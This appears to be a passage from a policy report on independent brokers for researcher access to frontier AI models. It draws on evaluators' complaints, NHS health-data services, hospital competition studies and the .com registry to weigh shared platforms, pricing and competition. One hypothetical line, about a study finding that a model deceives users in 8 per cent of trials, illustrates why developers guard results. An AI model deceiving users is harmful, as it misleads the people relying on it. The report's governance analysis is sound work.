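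These remarks show that complaining is awkward, but not how common the problems are, because they come from people who chose to comment, many within weeks of a new model's release. One participant thought evaluators might reasonably keep quiet about special access, because otherwise other groups would pester the developers for the same. Another said this was making the companies' arguments for them. A METR employee said METR would usually raise a lack of access in its published evaluation, and that it was not very adversarial with developers day to day. Complaint, which Hirschman called voice, is a weak remedy when the people with grievances depend on the goodwill of those they would complain about.

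Short testing windows are the other common complaint. Charnock and colleagues describe windows for testing before release that range from none to more than 20 business days, though they also say that no frontier company appears to have given outside evaluators more than 20. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones, and tend to find only the obvious problems. The embedded assessments of late 2026 last longer, but very few organisations have one.

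With longer windows, developers have to supervise testers for longer and may have to delay a release. The model can also change so much during 20 days that the released version no longer matches the tested one.

A broker could keep paperwork from using up the time researchers have with a model before its release, though it could do little about the release date itself. If vetting takes four weeks and the developer offers five days of access, only teams the broker has already vetted can take part.

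The closest figures to published waiting times for academic access are more than two years old. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reported that Anthropic assessed applications for research credits monthly and OpenAI took four to six weeks. OpenAI did not reply to rejected applicants. Both programmes mainly offered credits for using models through the public interface, which is much less than a broker would handle. Harrington and Vermeulen concluded that developers acted as gatekeepers and could favour research that suited their own priorities. They cited a finding that applicants believed it helped to know someone at OpenAI.

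### What happened when English hospitals competed

The English health service tried competition between hospitals twice, under different rules, and researchers measured what happened to patients. Patients paid nothing for treatment either time, so hospitals competed for public money, as brokers might.

From 1991, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals on behalf of patients. Buyers and hospitals bargained over price, among other things, although under the rules prices were supposed to equal average cost. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but no data on hospitals' death rates were public until 1999.

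Propper and colleagues studied emergency heart-attack patients aged 50 and over at 202 English hospital trusts between 1995 and 1998. They counted the trusts within a 30-minute drive of each hospital, adjusted for population, and compared death rates within 30 days of admission, which averaged 19 per cent. Hospitals with more rivals had higher death rates, after allowing for patients' age and sex, local unemployment, and the type and size of hospital. The rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher for hospitals at the 75th percentile for number of rivals than for those at the 25th. A second measure of competition gave a very similar figure.

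The effect is small, and the data are noisy. Of the tenth of hospitals with the lowest death rates in the first year, only 29 per cent were still in that group a year later. The study also compared different places in the same period, so unmeasured differences between big cities and small towns could explain part of the result.

Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used changes in policy to address the problem of comparing places. Ministers introduced hospital competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995, played it down for two years and then discouraged it. In the 2008 version, they again found that competition raised death rates, but also that it shortened waiting times. They concluded that hospitals had improved the aspects of care that buyers could see at the expense of those they could not.

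David Dranove and Mark Satterthwaite had already shown in theoretical work that the effect of competition depends on whether it makes buyers more sensitive to price or to quality. When prices are easy to see and quality is hard to judge, a hospital gains more customers by cutting its price than by improving its care, so quality can fall.

In 2006 the government let patients choose their hospital, published information about quality, and paid hospitals a fixed price for each treatment. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013) compared how outcomes then changed at hospitals with many nearby rivals and at hospitals with few. Where hospitals had more competition, death rates fell more, patients had shorter stays, and hospitals did not spend more. Zack Cooper and colleagues used a similar design in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) and found that heart-attack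 deaths fell faster in more competitive areas. The Nuffield Trust's *Competition* attributes the contrast with the 1990s to the fixed prices, which meant hospitals could compete only on quality. American studies had found the same pattern.

Critics pointed out that most heart-attack patients have little choice of hospital because an ambulance takes them to a nearby one. Bevan and Skellern (2011) reviewed the evidence from both periods in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* According to Medical Xpress (2011), they accepted that three studies of the later reforms showed a seemingly causal link between competition and lower mortality, but argued that "the jury is still out". Something else that changed faster in cities after 2006 could also explain the link.

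The usual reply is that heart-attack deaths reflect how well managers run the whole hospital, and that competition for other patients makes them run it better. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely fought constituencies, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper and colleagues used this to test the claim. According to Pack's *How increased 'competition' can improve hospitals*, they found that one additional rival hospital raised management quality by 0.4 standard deviations and survival after emergency heart attacks by 9.7 per cent. This is the best evidence here that rivalry reduces slack, and it comes from public hospitals whose managers had no profits to pursue.

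Competition does not always improve quality when the price is fixed. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, studied three planned treatments after the same reform. For hip and knee replacements, hospitals facing more rivals reduced quality and kept patients waiting longer. Moscelli and colleagues think the likely reason is that the fixed price left hospitals losing more money on these operations, so attracting more patients would have added to their losses.

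### A fixed fee and too many brokers

A funder could apply the rules that seem to have worked for hospitals to rival brokers. It could set one fee for everybody, high enough to cover the cost of a project, and publish each broker's results. That would encourage brokers to compete on whatever researchers could see.

| Part of the service | Who could judge it when choosing a broker |
|---|---|
| Time to a decision | Anyone, if brokers published their times |
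| Help with technical problems | Teams that had used the broker, and anyone they told |
| Security | Developers, from outside reviews, but few researchers |
| Fairness to unusual proposals | Almost nobody, unless independent reviewers checked refusals |
| Support in disputes over redactions | Few people, since the disputes would usually be confidential |

Competition would be most likely to improve the first two. A broker might save money on the others without losing customers, as the 1990s hospitals apparently did on care that nobody measured.

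The fee also determines how many brokers there are. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that free entry can produce too many firms when each has to pay a set-up cost. An entrant earns income from every customer it wins, but society gains little from its set-up cost if those customers came from an existing firm.

Suppose a funder paid a fixed fee of $130,000 per project, so 200 teams still applied. A sole broker would have a surplus of $7.5 million. A rival that took half the projects would earn $7 million above its marginal costs, enough to cover its $6.5 million in fixed costs and leave each broker with $0.5 million. The funder's bill and the amount of research would stay the same, but $6.5 million of the surplus would now go on a second set of fixed costs. The rival would lose money and stay out if the fee were below $125,000, the same minimum that Stiglitz's formula gave.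 A funder that wanted brokers to compete on quality at a fixed fee would therefore have to pay at least that much for each project.

Mankiw and Whinston's result weakens if the entrant offers something different, because some of its customers are then new to the market. For example, if a broker specialising in biological risks enabled projects that were each worth $50,000 more than they cost to run, it would need 130 of them to justify its fixed costs. That is many times the number of outside groups with announced deals in late 2026.

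### Brokers competing for developers

Two brokers would compete for developers as well as researchers, and losing a developer would hurt a broker far more than losing a research institution. A broker with 200 projects at $92,500 each, spread evenly over five developers and 40 institutions, would have $1.3 million less to cover its fixed costs if a developer left and $162,500 less if an institution left.

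A developer can more credibly threaten to leave a broker that has a rival. If it leaves a sole broker, it has to explain why outsiders can no longer study its models. If there are two brokers, it can move to the more accommodating one and still say publicly that it works with independent researchers. Competition could therefore lead both brokers to refuse more projects and allow more redactions.

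Competition among brokers could lower quality, as it appears to have done among credit-rating agencies. Companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings, while investors rely on them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting defaults. The comparison is imperfect because a broker would not judge a developer's models itself, but it would decide which researchers can and would handle what they are allowed to publish.

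Miles Brundage runs AVERI, the audit institute that took part in the double-blind test. According to MINT Research, he raised the possibility that "auditees can pay but not select", along with pooled funding from the industry. The same payment rule would suit a broker. He was most confident that an explicit policy was better than drifting into dependence on the companies' money, and gave financial auditing as the example to avoid. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from six of them, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

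For a broker, the rule could work as a levy fixed in advance. Five developers would each pay $3.7 million a year to cover the $18.5 million cost of 200 projects. An independent panel would choose the projects, so a developer could not reward the broker for friendly choices or save money by complaining about unfriendly ones.

The rule also needs to limit vetoes, because a developer that can refuse any project still has a large say in which ones are selected. Harrington and Vermeulen compared two models. In the first, which four researchers proposed in a 2022 article published by Stanford University, a review board would recommend projects and the developer would make the final decision. Under the second, the EU's Digital Services Act, a large online platform can object to a vetted researcher's request for data only if it does not have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger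 its security or confidential information.

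## England's health data: from many secure environments towards one service

Medical researchers in England already work much as a broker's customers would. They study National Health Service (NHS) patient records, and the NHS is moving away from sending out copies. Researchers describe their project, show that they have the right training, sign agreements and wait for approval. They then analyse the records inside a secure data environment, also called a trusted research environment, which is usually a remote desktop that has statistical software and logs what they do. Before a table or chart can leave the environment, staff check that nobody could identify a patient from it. Melanie Ivarsson, who runs the new national service for health data, compared this to a reading library rather than a lending library in evidence to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation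 in the NHS* (2026).

England has spent four years running many of these environments at once, and the government is now building a single way into them.

### Eleven regional environments

In 2022 the doctor and researcher Ben Goldacre wrote a review for the health secretary on the use of NHS data. His team interviewed more than 300 people and made 185 recommendations (Bennett Institute, *Goldacre Review outlines how to achieve better, broader and safer use*, 2022). In *Better, Broader, Safer*, Goldacre and Morley (2022) wanted to end the practice of sending out large files of GP (family doctor) records with the names replaced by codes. Someone who knows a few facts about a patient, such as the dates of two operations, may still be able to pick out that person's record.

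The main proposal in the summary *Goldacre Report* (2022) is "a small number of secure analytics platforms". The reasons for having few were partly about security and partly about how analysts work. If everyone used the same standard environment, analysts could reuse each other's code, and the health service could set faster access rules for people it already trusted. The review also recommended that every environment publish a log of its activity.

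The government announced £200 million for its new health data strategies and the accompanying repositories. From 2022 the NHS funded eleven regional environments, and NHS England runs a national one. The fullest account of these environments is Nesta's *HDRS digital ecosystem analysis*, which Wellcome, a medical research charity, commissioned to prepare for the national service. It describes the regional environments as "isolated islands", with different technology and no standard way to run one analysis across several. Some have supported research for years, while others are only now piloting theirs with their first customers.

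Each of the eleven environments holds the records of its own region, so a researcher who is unhappy with the service in Wessex cannot get the same patients' records from London. The environments therefore do not compete as two access brokers would, and researchers who need the whole country have to deal with all eleven. This matches the case in the earlier count of contracts where each developer signs with only one broker and institutions have to join every broker. If 40 institutions each wanted records from all eleven regions, they would sign 440 agreements. A single service would need 51, one with each region and one with each institution.

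### The Health Data Research Service

Cathie Sudlow, chief scientist of the research institute HDR UK, led the next review, *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024). The chief medical officer for England, the national statistician and a director of NHS England commissioned it. According to HDR UK's *Independent review maps a route to transform the UK's health data system* (2024), scientists often waited months or years for secure access to data. Digital Health's *UK 'not maximising the benefits of health data', says Sudlow review* reports that the obstacles could delay or prevent hundreds of studies. Sudlow argued that the country had too many secure environments with inconsistent standards, and recommended a national health data service.

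Five months later, in April 2025, the government announced the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) with up to £600 million in funding. The government is providing £500 million over five years and Wellcome £100 million. HDR UK's *A defining moment* welcomed the service as the review's central recommendation, though HDR UK had supported the review and was not neutral. A government press release, *Healthcare innovator appointed to Health Data Research Service* (2026), promised a single access point where researchers would not have to apply several times for the same project. It said the service would become operational in December 2026.

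HDRS has much less in place than those announcements suggest. In June 2026 it had nine staff, and its business case for the first year was still going through the Treasury. Ivarsson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that about half of the first year's funding would maintain existing infrastructure, including the regional and national environments. In October HDRS announced funding for 43 technical projects. Allen (2026) describes them in *Funding awarded for three national health data transformation projects* as ways to strengthen the foundations of health data research. In *Health Data Research Service*, NHS England promised the first services by the end of 2026, with the core capabilities to follow in stages.

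HDRS will combine the applications and contracts but leave most of the platforms separate. Becaris Publishing's *Health Data Research Service* presents the service as a layer for coordination and access, with the records staying where they are. Nicola Blackwood, who chairs HDRS, told the Lords that the public was rightly uncomfortable with one "data lake" under a single controller, and that newer technology made one unnecessary.

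### How long researchers wait

NHS England already takes requests for many of its national datasets through a single service, the Data Access Request Service, but access is still slow. According to Nesta, requests typically take six months or more, and one study took two and a half years from setting up to receiving its data.

Most of the delay comes after the application arrives. A project may need approval from an ethics committee, from a group that advises on the use of identifiable records without consent, and from the data access committee of each organisation that holds the records. These bodies usually review a project one after another. Four six-week reviews would take 24 weeks in sequence, but only six if they all ran at once. The last committee can also reject a project that the others have approved, after the project's funder has committed the money.

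Organisations repeat checks that others have already made. A national registry of vetted researchers exists, but it is short of investment, and many data holders don't recognise it. Researchers who have finished their training have to prove it again to each new data holder. Companies planning clinical trials fare worse, because they may have to negotiate separately with more than 100 hospital trusts.

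Ivarsson wants to cut the wait from "years or months to weeks". She told the Lords there was no point in putting a front door on a set of rooms if everyone then had to go through the same procedure in each. HDRS can recommend that another body give up its separate approval, but that body must agree. Margaret Jones, a committee member, worried that HDRS could become another layer of bureaucracy. Her worry is reasonable, since the existing front door was also meant to simplify access.

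The wait has also pushed users elsewhere. Ivarsson said that many small companies have stopped trying to use British data and often buy access in other countries. Nesta notes that commercial firms such as IQVIA can sell health data partly because they are faster and more responsive than public services. Competition from these firms has not yet made the NHS quick, probably because few NHS organisations lose income when a researcher goes abroad.

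### OpenSAFELY: sending the code to the records

OpenSAFELY began during the Covid-19 pandemic and lets researchers analyse GP records without seeing them. Suppose a team wants to know whether people over 65 who take a certain blood pressure drug fall more often. The team writes code that selects the patients, counts the falls and compares those who take the drug with those who don't. It tests the code on synthetic data, which consists of invented patient records in the same format as the real ones. OpenSAFELY then runs the code inside the systems of TPP and EMIS, the companies whose software stores GP records. The team receives a table of totals after checks that the numbers don't reveal anything about an individual.

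This is close to the 2024 enclave pilot, but without the enclave, so everyone has to trust the GP software companies that host the work.

OpenSAFELY reached over 98 per cent of English GP practices during the pandemic under emergency approvals. By February 2026, 92 per cent of practices had joined for other research. The regional environments together have agreements with just over a third of practices. A ministerial direction and OpenSAFELY's record during the pandemic explain part of the difference. But GPs who are legally responsible for their patients' records also have good reason to prefer a system that never lets the records out.

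This protection gives researchers less flexibility. Nesta reports that strict "eyes-off" methods are unsuitable when researchers need to explore the data, judge its quality or satisfy a drug regulator. For example, if one practice records falls under an unusual code, a researcher who could see its records might notice, but the table of totals would show too few falls. OpenSAFELY also needs the software companies to cooperate.

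HDRS is testing whether it can combine the two approaches. One of its October projects will assess what the South West environment would need in order to adopt OpenSAFELY's tools.

The published usage figures cover different things, so they are more useful for showing the range of activity than for ranking the services. The figures for the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a long-running government service that supplies anonymised GP records, come from the press release *Global impact of UK health data resource highlighted in newly published paper*. The rest come from Nesta's analysis.

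| Service | What researchers get | Published scale |
|---|---|---|
| Regional environments | Linked hospital and GP records for one region | Agreements with over a third of GP practices |
| OpenSAFELY | Totals from GP records they never see | 92% of practices joined for non-pandemic research |
| CPRD | Anonymised GP records, often linked to hospital data | 3,779 publications from 1988 to 2024 |
| NHS DigiTrials | Help in finding patients for clinical trials | About ten trials a year under its pilot rules |
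| Dementia Platform UK | More than 100 datasets on 3.5 million people | 36 studies under way and over 50 papers a year |

### Why keep the regions?

The main argument for regional environments is public trust. National schemes to collect GP records have gone badly in England. One, care.data, collapsed after patients and doctors objected, and the number of people opting out of data sharing jumped when the government tried again in 2021. About 5.4 per cent of the population has now opted out. If these people differ from everyone else, research on the remaining records can give wrong answers. A scandal at one service can therefore damage the data for all the others by leading more people to opt out.

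*New initiatives in the English NHS to invest more in health data*, a short article published in a journal for GPs in 2022, criticised the government for presenting the new platforms as a technical matter. It suggested that they would be more likely to succeed if local doctors whom people already knew endorsed them. Four years later, Ivarsson similarly told the Lords that people take comfort from local services and understand them better.

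The evidence for this is mixed. Nearly two-thirds of GP practices have no agreement to share records with a regional environment, while almost all have signed up to a national service that lets nobody see the records. Local trust probably matters, but the design of the system seems to matter at least as much.

The argument from expertise is stronger. Hospital records are much harder to use than GP records because they are spread across so many systems. Nesta lists 15 separate systems in a single hospital trust, for services from maternity to radiotherapy, and connecting to them takes months of work. The environments with the deepest connections grew out of partnerships between universities and hospitals, such as those around Oxford, Southampton, Birmingham, Bradford and Cambridge. Some are adding scans and genetic data. A national team would have to acquire that local knowledge from scratch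 or employ the same people.

Regions can also try different things. In another October project, the North East and North Cumbria environment will adopt a standard set of diabetes data and publish its code, while teams from two other environments observe whether the approach would work for them. But these experiments benefit the country only if other regions copy what works, and most regions' systems are too different for that to be easy. Code written in one environment may not run in another because the software and file systems differ. HDRS says it chose its 43 projects partly because others could reuse the results.

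Nesta warns that a single national environment could also become a bottleneck or a single point of failure. Rare diseases, however, are a good reason to combine the regions' data. If a condition affects one person in 100,000, a region of five million people has about 50 cases, which may be too few for a useful study, while England has more than 500.

### Does one service cost less?

Consolidation is assumed to save money, but the English evidence doesn't show that it would. There are no before-and-after costs to compare because the government has not merged the regional environments, and the Nesta analysis explicitly excludes detailed financial modelling. The case for one service has rested mainly on researchers' time, the number of separate negotiations and the studies that never happened. These are real problems, but they are weak evidence that eleven environments cost more to run than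 one.

The budget gives only a rough idea of the running costs. If HDRS spent its £600 million evenly over five years, it would spend £120 million a year. Half of that, divided among the eleven regional environments, the national one, OpenSAFELY and DigiTrials, is about £4.3 million each. The real figure could be quite different, since a new organisation usually spends less in its first year and the services vary in size, but the estimate is of the same order as the $5 million a year assumed earlier for a broker's platform.

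Merging the regional environments would save less than ten-elevenths of their cost, because much of the work is connecting hospital systems and cleaning the records, and a single organisation would have just as many hospitals to connect. The savings would probably come from the costs that each environment repeats, such as security reviews, software, management and the design of the access process. Some of these costs would also fall if the environments stayed separate but shared software and standards. *Health Data Research Service (HDRS) Digital Ecosystem Analysis*, the full version of the Nesta report, attributes much of the fragmentation to the lack of an organisation responsible for setting common standards.

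In the short run, moving to one service will cost more, because HDRS has to pay for its own staff and technology while keeping the existing environments running. It will save money only if it later closes or simplifies some of them, which the regions may resist.

HDRS is also meant to support itself by about 2030, and government rules require its charges to cover the full cost of the service. *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, points out that HDRS has funding for only five years. Pharmaceutical companies can pay full-cost fees more easily than university researchers. Ivarsson said HDRS would learn from services that charge different customers different prices, but in June it had not settled its own charges. If the charges are too high for academics, a simpler application process will be of little use to them.

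### From patient records to AI models

NHS organisations rarely accept each other's checks on researchers, which is the clearest warning for an access broker. They work for the same health service, don't sell competing products, and can use a national registry of vetted researchers, but researchers still have to be vetted repeatedly. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and have much more reason to insist on their own checks, so a broker should not count on savings from shared vetting.

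Government can also push the NHS in ways it can't push AI companies. HDRS is a government-owned company, and a ministerial direction helped OpenSAFELY extend beyond the pandemic. Even with that authority, there are more than four years between Goldacre's review and the planned opening of HDRS. AI developers are private companies, so a broker would mostly have to persuade them.

Hospitals and AI developers also have different secrets to protect. A hospital worries about exposing a patient, and releasing only totals usually prevents this because a figure for 10,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A developer may worry about the total itself. If a study finds that a model deceives users in 8 per cent of trials, no individual loses privacy, but a competitor could use the figure in its advertising. Detailed results, such as log-probabilities, can also reveal how the model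 works. A broker could borrow the practice of checking every result before release, but it would need new rules for what to look for.

That check is useful only if people respect it. According to medConfidential, NHS England's environment paused a project that had trained an AI model on patient records because the team had broken the rules. It says the team had already publicised the model's success without asking for any results to leave the environment. This is one side's account of a dispute, but it suggests that a secure environment can stop files from leaving without stopping researchers from making claims about what they found. A broker would need rules for announcements as well as for data, and developers would want to be sure those rules applied equally to researchers who criticised their models and those who praised them.

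A single service is also less necessary for AI models than for health records. A study of diabetes may need the same patient's GP visits, hospital admissions and prescriptions, which different organisations hold, so somebody has to bring the records together. A researcher can test each of five AI models on its developer's servers and then compare the results. A single service also saves a drug company 99 negotiations if it would otherwise deal with 100 hospital trusts, but saves a researcher only four if they would otherwise deal with five developers.

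A broker could copy OpenSAFELY more directly than any other part of the English experience. Researchers would send their code to run wherever the developer kept the model. A developer might agree to this even if it refused to let its model out, as a GP practice might with its patient records. The method suits a team with a finished test better than one searching a model's activations for a pattern it can't yet describe, because the second team has to look at many numbers before it knows which ones matter.

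Delays also matter more with AI models than with health data. Ten years of patient records will be just as useful after a six-month wait, but a team that waited six months to test an unreleased model would probably find that the public had been using it for most of that time.

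## A shared secure platform with competing brokers

Under the earlier assumptions, a second broker costs $6.5 million a year, and $5 million of that pays for another secure platform. If every broker used the same platform, researchers could have a choice of broker for much less. Economists call this vertical separation, in which one operator runs the part of a service that would be wasteful to duplicate and several firms compete to provide the rest. Many countries supply electricity this way, with one set of wires and many companies selling power over it.

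England's new health data service will have a single application process but leave most of the platforms separate. Access to AI models suits the reverse, with one shared platform and separate brokers reviewing applications, because duplicating the platform is expensive, while reviewing an application takes about the same staff time whoever does it.

### Dividing up a broker's work

A job belongs on the shared platform if its cost hardly changes with the number of projects and if researchers would gain little from a choice of supplier. Brokers should compete over jobs that take staff time on every project, especially those whose quality researchers can judge for themselves.

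| Job | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running, reviewing and monitoring the enclave software | Shared platform | Costs about the same for 20 projects as for 200 |
| Accounts and access logs | Shared platform | One place to close an account when a project ends |
| Contract terms with developers | Shared text, which each broker signs | One negotiation serves everyone |
| Background checks | Brokers, to a common standard | Cost grows with the number of researchers |
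| Help with proposals and technical problems | Brokers | Researchers notice good and bad help |
| Review of code and results | Brokers, with spot checks by the platform | Takes staff time, but one careless review endangers everyone |
| Disputes over redactions | Brokers, with an outside appeal panel | Researchers need someone on their side |

The hardest decision is whether the platform or the brokers should review code and results. A broker that competes for researchers may be tempted to review leniently, and a leak would hurt the other brokers too. But if the platform did all the reviewing, it would be the sole gatekeeper and have a strong incentive to refuse unusual projects. Brokers could do the main review while the platform rechecked one project in ten and suspended brokers that missed serious problems. At $30,000 a review, the platform would have to pay $600,000 a year to recheck 20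 projects.

Brokers can keep doing background checks if the checks are portable, meaning that every broker and developer accepts a check done by any broker. The record would show who verified the researcher's identity, employer, funding and training, when they did so, and for which access level. Each developer would still have to look for conflicts with its own business. Without portable checks, a team that switched brokers would have to pay for a new $20,000 check, so its first broker could charge almost $20,000 more than a rival for a single project and still be cheaper overall.

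The NHS experience suggests that getting developers to accept these checks would be difficult. They might agree if the standard settled who pays when a check turns out to be wrong. The platform could also require developers to accept the checks before connecting, while letting them reject a particular person for a stated reason.

### What a second broker would then cost

Suppose that $4 million of the $5 million platform cost is common to all brokers, and that each broker spends the other $1 million on its own managers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts cut the cost of connecting one broker to one developer from $300,000 a year to $100,000. With five developers, *b* brokers and *q* projects, the total cost in millions of dollars is

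*C* = 4 + 1.5*b* + 0.06*q*.

At 200 projects, one broker costs $17.5 million and two cost $19 million, which is 9 per cent more.

| Arrangement, at 200 projects | One broker | Two brokers | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate platforms, negotiated contracts | $18.5m | $25.0m | $6.5m (35%) |
| Separate platforms, standard contracts | $17.5m | $23.0m | $5.5m (31%) |
| Shared platform, negotiated contracts | $18.5m | $21.0m | $2.5m (14%) |
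| Shared platform, standard contracts | $17.5m | $19.0m | $1.5m (9%) |

Competition would have to cut the cost of a project by 12.5 per cent to pay for the second broker, compared with 54 per cent under the original assumptions. At 60 projects a year, the necessary cut would be 42 per cent.

These figures depend on how much of the platform the brokers can share. If half of the $5 million were common, the second broker would add $3 million, or 17 per cent. The model also assumes that the $4 million covers the engineering needed to connect each developer to the platform. If this engineering cost another $200,000 per developer, both totals would rise by $1 million, but the second broker would still add only $1.5 million.

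A shared platform would also make entry easier. A newcomer would need the platform's approval instead of five approvals, and might have sunk costs of $500,000 for contracts and $100,000 for a review of its own staff and procedures. If an incumbent took six months to respond to a new rival, it could overcharge by about $6,000 a project without attracting entry, compared with $17,000 without the shared platform. Entry could become too easy, though. Six brokers on one platform would cost $25 million, as much as two brokers with a platform each.

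### The .com registry

Internet addresses ending in .com have worked this way since the late 1990s. One company, Verisign, runs the registry, which is the master list of .com names and the computers that look them up. Customers buy names from registrars such as GoDaddy, which set their own retail prices and pay Verisign a yearly wholesale price for each name. If two registries ran the same ending, they could sell the same name to different people, so each ending needs a single registry. The OECD's *Generic Top Level Domain Names* (2004) points out that this gives any registry a degree of monopoly power.

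Before the split, Network Solutions, which Verisign bought in 2000, ran the registry and was also the only seller. It charged $70 for a two-year registration. According to Internet News' *Domain Price War Begins* (1999), a German registrar undercut it in August 1999 with an offer of about $43.50. Customers can now choose from more than 2,800 accredited registrars, according to Verisign's *Setting the Record Straight*.

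ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, awards the registry contract. Its *COM Registry Agreement* requires Verisign to give every accredited registrar the same connection to the system, the same software on the same schedule and the same access to support staff. Verisign cannot act as a .com registrar or own more than 15 per cent of one. It does not own the registration data and must help to transfer the registry if ICANN ends the contract.

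The contract also caps the wholesale price and lets Verisign raise the cap by up to 7 per cent in each of the last four years of every six-year period. In practice Verisign charges the maximum, and the price rose from $7.85 in 2018 to $10.26 in September 2024. Domain Name Wire's *Verisign raising wholesale .com prices* (2026) reports that it will rise to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, and calculates that it could reach $13.42 by the end of the current period. Murphy (2026), in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed*, notes that Verisign has always used its power to raise prices, although it froze them in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic.

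Whether .com's price is fair depends on the comparison. Verisign compares it with the prices of other domain endings, and said in 2024 that .com cost less than 87 per cent of the 448 for which it had data. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jerrold Nadler compare it with costs in a letter (Senator Warren's office, 2024), repeating a claim that rivals could run .com for as little as $1 a name.

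Cost is the better comparison for existing customers, because a business that has used a .com address for years cannot move to a cheaper ending without losing visitors. Verisign reported revenue of $1.66 billion and operating income of $1.12 billion for 2025, so it spent about $540 million. According to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026), .com and .net together had 179.1 million names in mid-2026. The cost was therefore about $3 a name, so the $1 claim looks too low for the service as Verisign runs it, but the wholesale price is more than three times the cost.

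CircleID's *Is Verisign a Monopoly?* accepts that there is a reasonable case that Verisign overcharges, and asks why anyone should care. The amount is small for each customer, but the latest 71-cent rise alone brings in more than $100 million a year if Verisign keeps the roughly 150 million .com names it had in 2024.

The bodies that might have lowered the price had little bargaining power. The NTIA, a part of the US Commerce Department with its own Verisign agreement, wanted a lower price when that agreement came up for renewal in 2024. According to NTIA's *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024), any change needed Verisign's consent, the talks failed, and the agreement renewed automatically. ICANN's contract also renews unless Verisign fails to correct a serious breach. ICANN also depends on .com for money. Before the renewal, ICANN (2024) reported to its board that the registry had supplied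 about $38 million in the 2024 financial year, or 44 per cent of what all registries paid.

The US Justice Department has recommended competitive bidding when registry contracts come up for renewal, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Open Inquiry into NTIA's Online Domain Name Registry Contracts*. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024), a campaign group, wrote to the NTIA that an earlier contest for .net had cut its wholesale price from $6 to $3.50. Verisign replies that secure contracts encourage long-term investment, and that .com has been available without interruption for more than 27 years. A bidder promising a very low price might not match that strong record, but a funder could require the same reliability from every bidder.

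Competition among registrars has therefore given customers a choice of seller without limiting what the registry charges. A shared platform for AI access would need its own price limit and a contract that funders could put out to bid. It would be easier to replace than a registry, because cost is the only obstacle to running two platforms at once.

### What brokers would pay for the platform

An unregulated platform could take all the benefit of competition among brokers. Suppose competition drives brokers' prices down to the $60,000 a project costs them plus the platform's fee, and ignore their fixed costs. With the earlier demand formula, *q* = 385 − 2*p*, the platform makes the most money by charging $66,250 a project. Researchers then pay $126,250, the same as an unregulated sole broker would charge, and the platform collects $8.8 million a year against costs of $4 million.

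With only one broker on the unregulated platform, the result would be even worse. The broker would add its own mark-up to the platform's, which economists call double marginalisation. Researchers would pay about $159,000, and the number of projects would fall to 66.

A funder could instead limit the platform's fees to what covers its costs. With 200 projects, the fee would be $20,000 a project, and two brokers would have to charge $95,000 a project to cover all costs. But with 60 projects the fee would rise to about $67,000, which would drive away some of the remaining teams. It would be better for outside money to cover the platform's $4 million, so that brokers paid only the small extra cost of each project. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common fund for assessments. Under the fixed levy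 described earlier, five developers could cover the platform for $800,000 each.

### A platform owner with its own broker

The price is harder to set if the platform's owner also runs a broker, because any project a rival wins may be one the owner would otherwise have won. In *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, Baumol and Sidak defended the efficient component pricing rule. Under this rule, a rival pays the direct cost of using the platform plus the owner's opportunity cost, which is the profit the owner gives up by letting the rival serve the customer.

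Suppose the owner charges researchers $100,000 a project. Its own broker spends $60,000 on each one, and each project adds $5,000 to the cost of running the platform. That leaves the owner $35,000 per project towards its fixed costs and profit. The rule sets the rival's fee at $40,000, which is the $5,000 added cost plus the $35,000 the owner gives up. A rival that can do the broker's work for $55,000 can charge researchers $95,000 and win the project. A rival that needs $65,000 would have to charge $105,000, so it stays out. The owner earns $35,000 whichever broker does the project, so it has no reason to obstruct a more efficient rival.

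Their rejoinder to critics, also titled *The Pricing of Inputs Sold to Competitors*, reports that the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted the rule in a telecommunications case.

The main objection is that the rule protects whatever profit the owner was already making. Economides and White argue in *Access and Interconnection Pricing* that keeping out a less efficient rival can be harmful when the owner's price is well above its costs. In the example, suppose the rival that needs $65,000 paid only the $5,000 direct cost of access. It could offer a price of $70,000, and the owner would have to match it. Under the earlier demand formula, 60 more projects would go ahead, with a total value $1.2 million greater than their cost. But the owner would then earn only $5,000 a project, far too little to pay for the platform, so the lower fee works only if someone else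 covers the fixed cost.

*The Access Pricing Problem* shows that the opportunity cost is also smaller when a rival offers a different product or can bypass the owner's facility. If half of a rival's projects came from biologists who would never have used the owner's broker, the owner would lose an average of $17,500 in profit per project, and the right fee would fall from $40,000 to $22,500.

An owner can also favour its own broker without changing the fee. It could run its own customers' jobs first, give rivals new tools a month late, or use what it learns from their applications to approach their clients. Verisign's contract forbids it from giving some registrars better access than others, but detecting such favouritism takes constant checking. A ban on owning a broker is simpler and removes the need for the pricing rule, since an owner without a broker loses no profit when another broker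 wins a project. The NTIA bans Verisign from acting as a .com registrar, but notes that this ban is not standard for other registries. For AI access, the ban would be worth having from the start. Its main drawback is that the organisation best able to run the platform might also have made the best broker.

### The cost of coordination

Splitting the work among organisations creates problems that a single broker would avoid. If a team's probe crashes on an unreleased model, the fault could lie in the team's code, the broker's settings, the platform's software or the developer's model, and each organisation may blame another. In a single broker, one manager could send an engineer to find the cause. Improvements may also come more slowly, because a broker that pays for a faster tool to read activations would have to persuade the platform to install it, and its rivals would get the tool on the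 same day.

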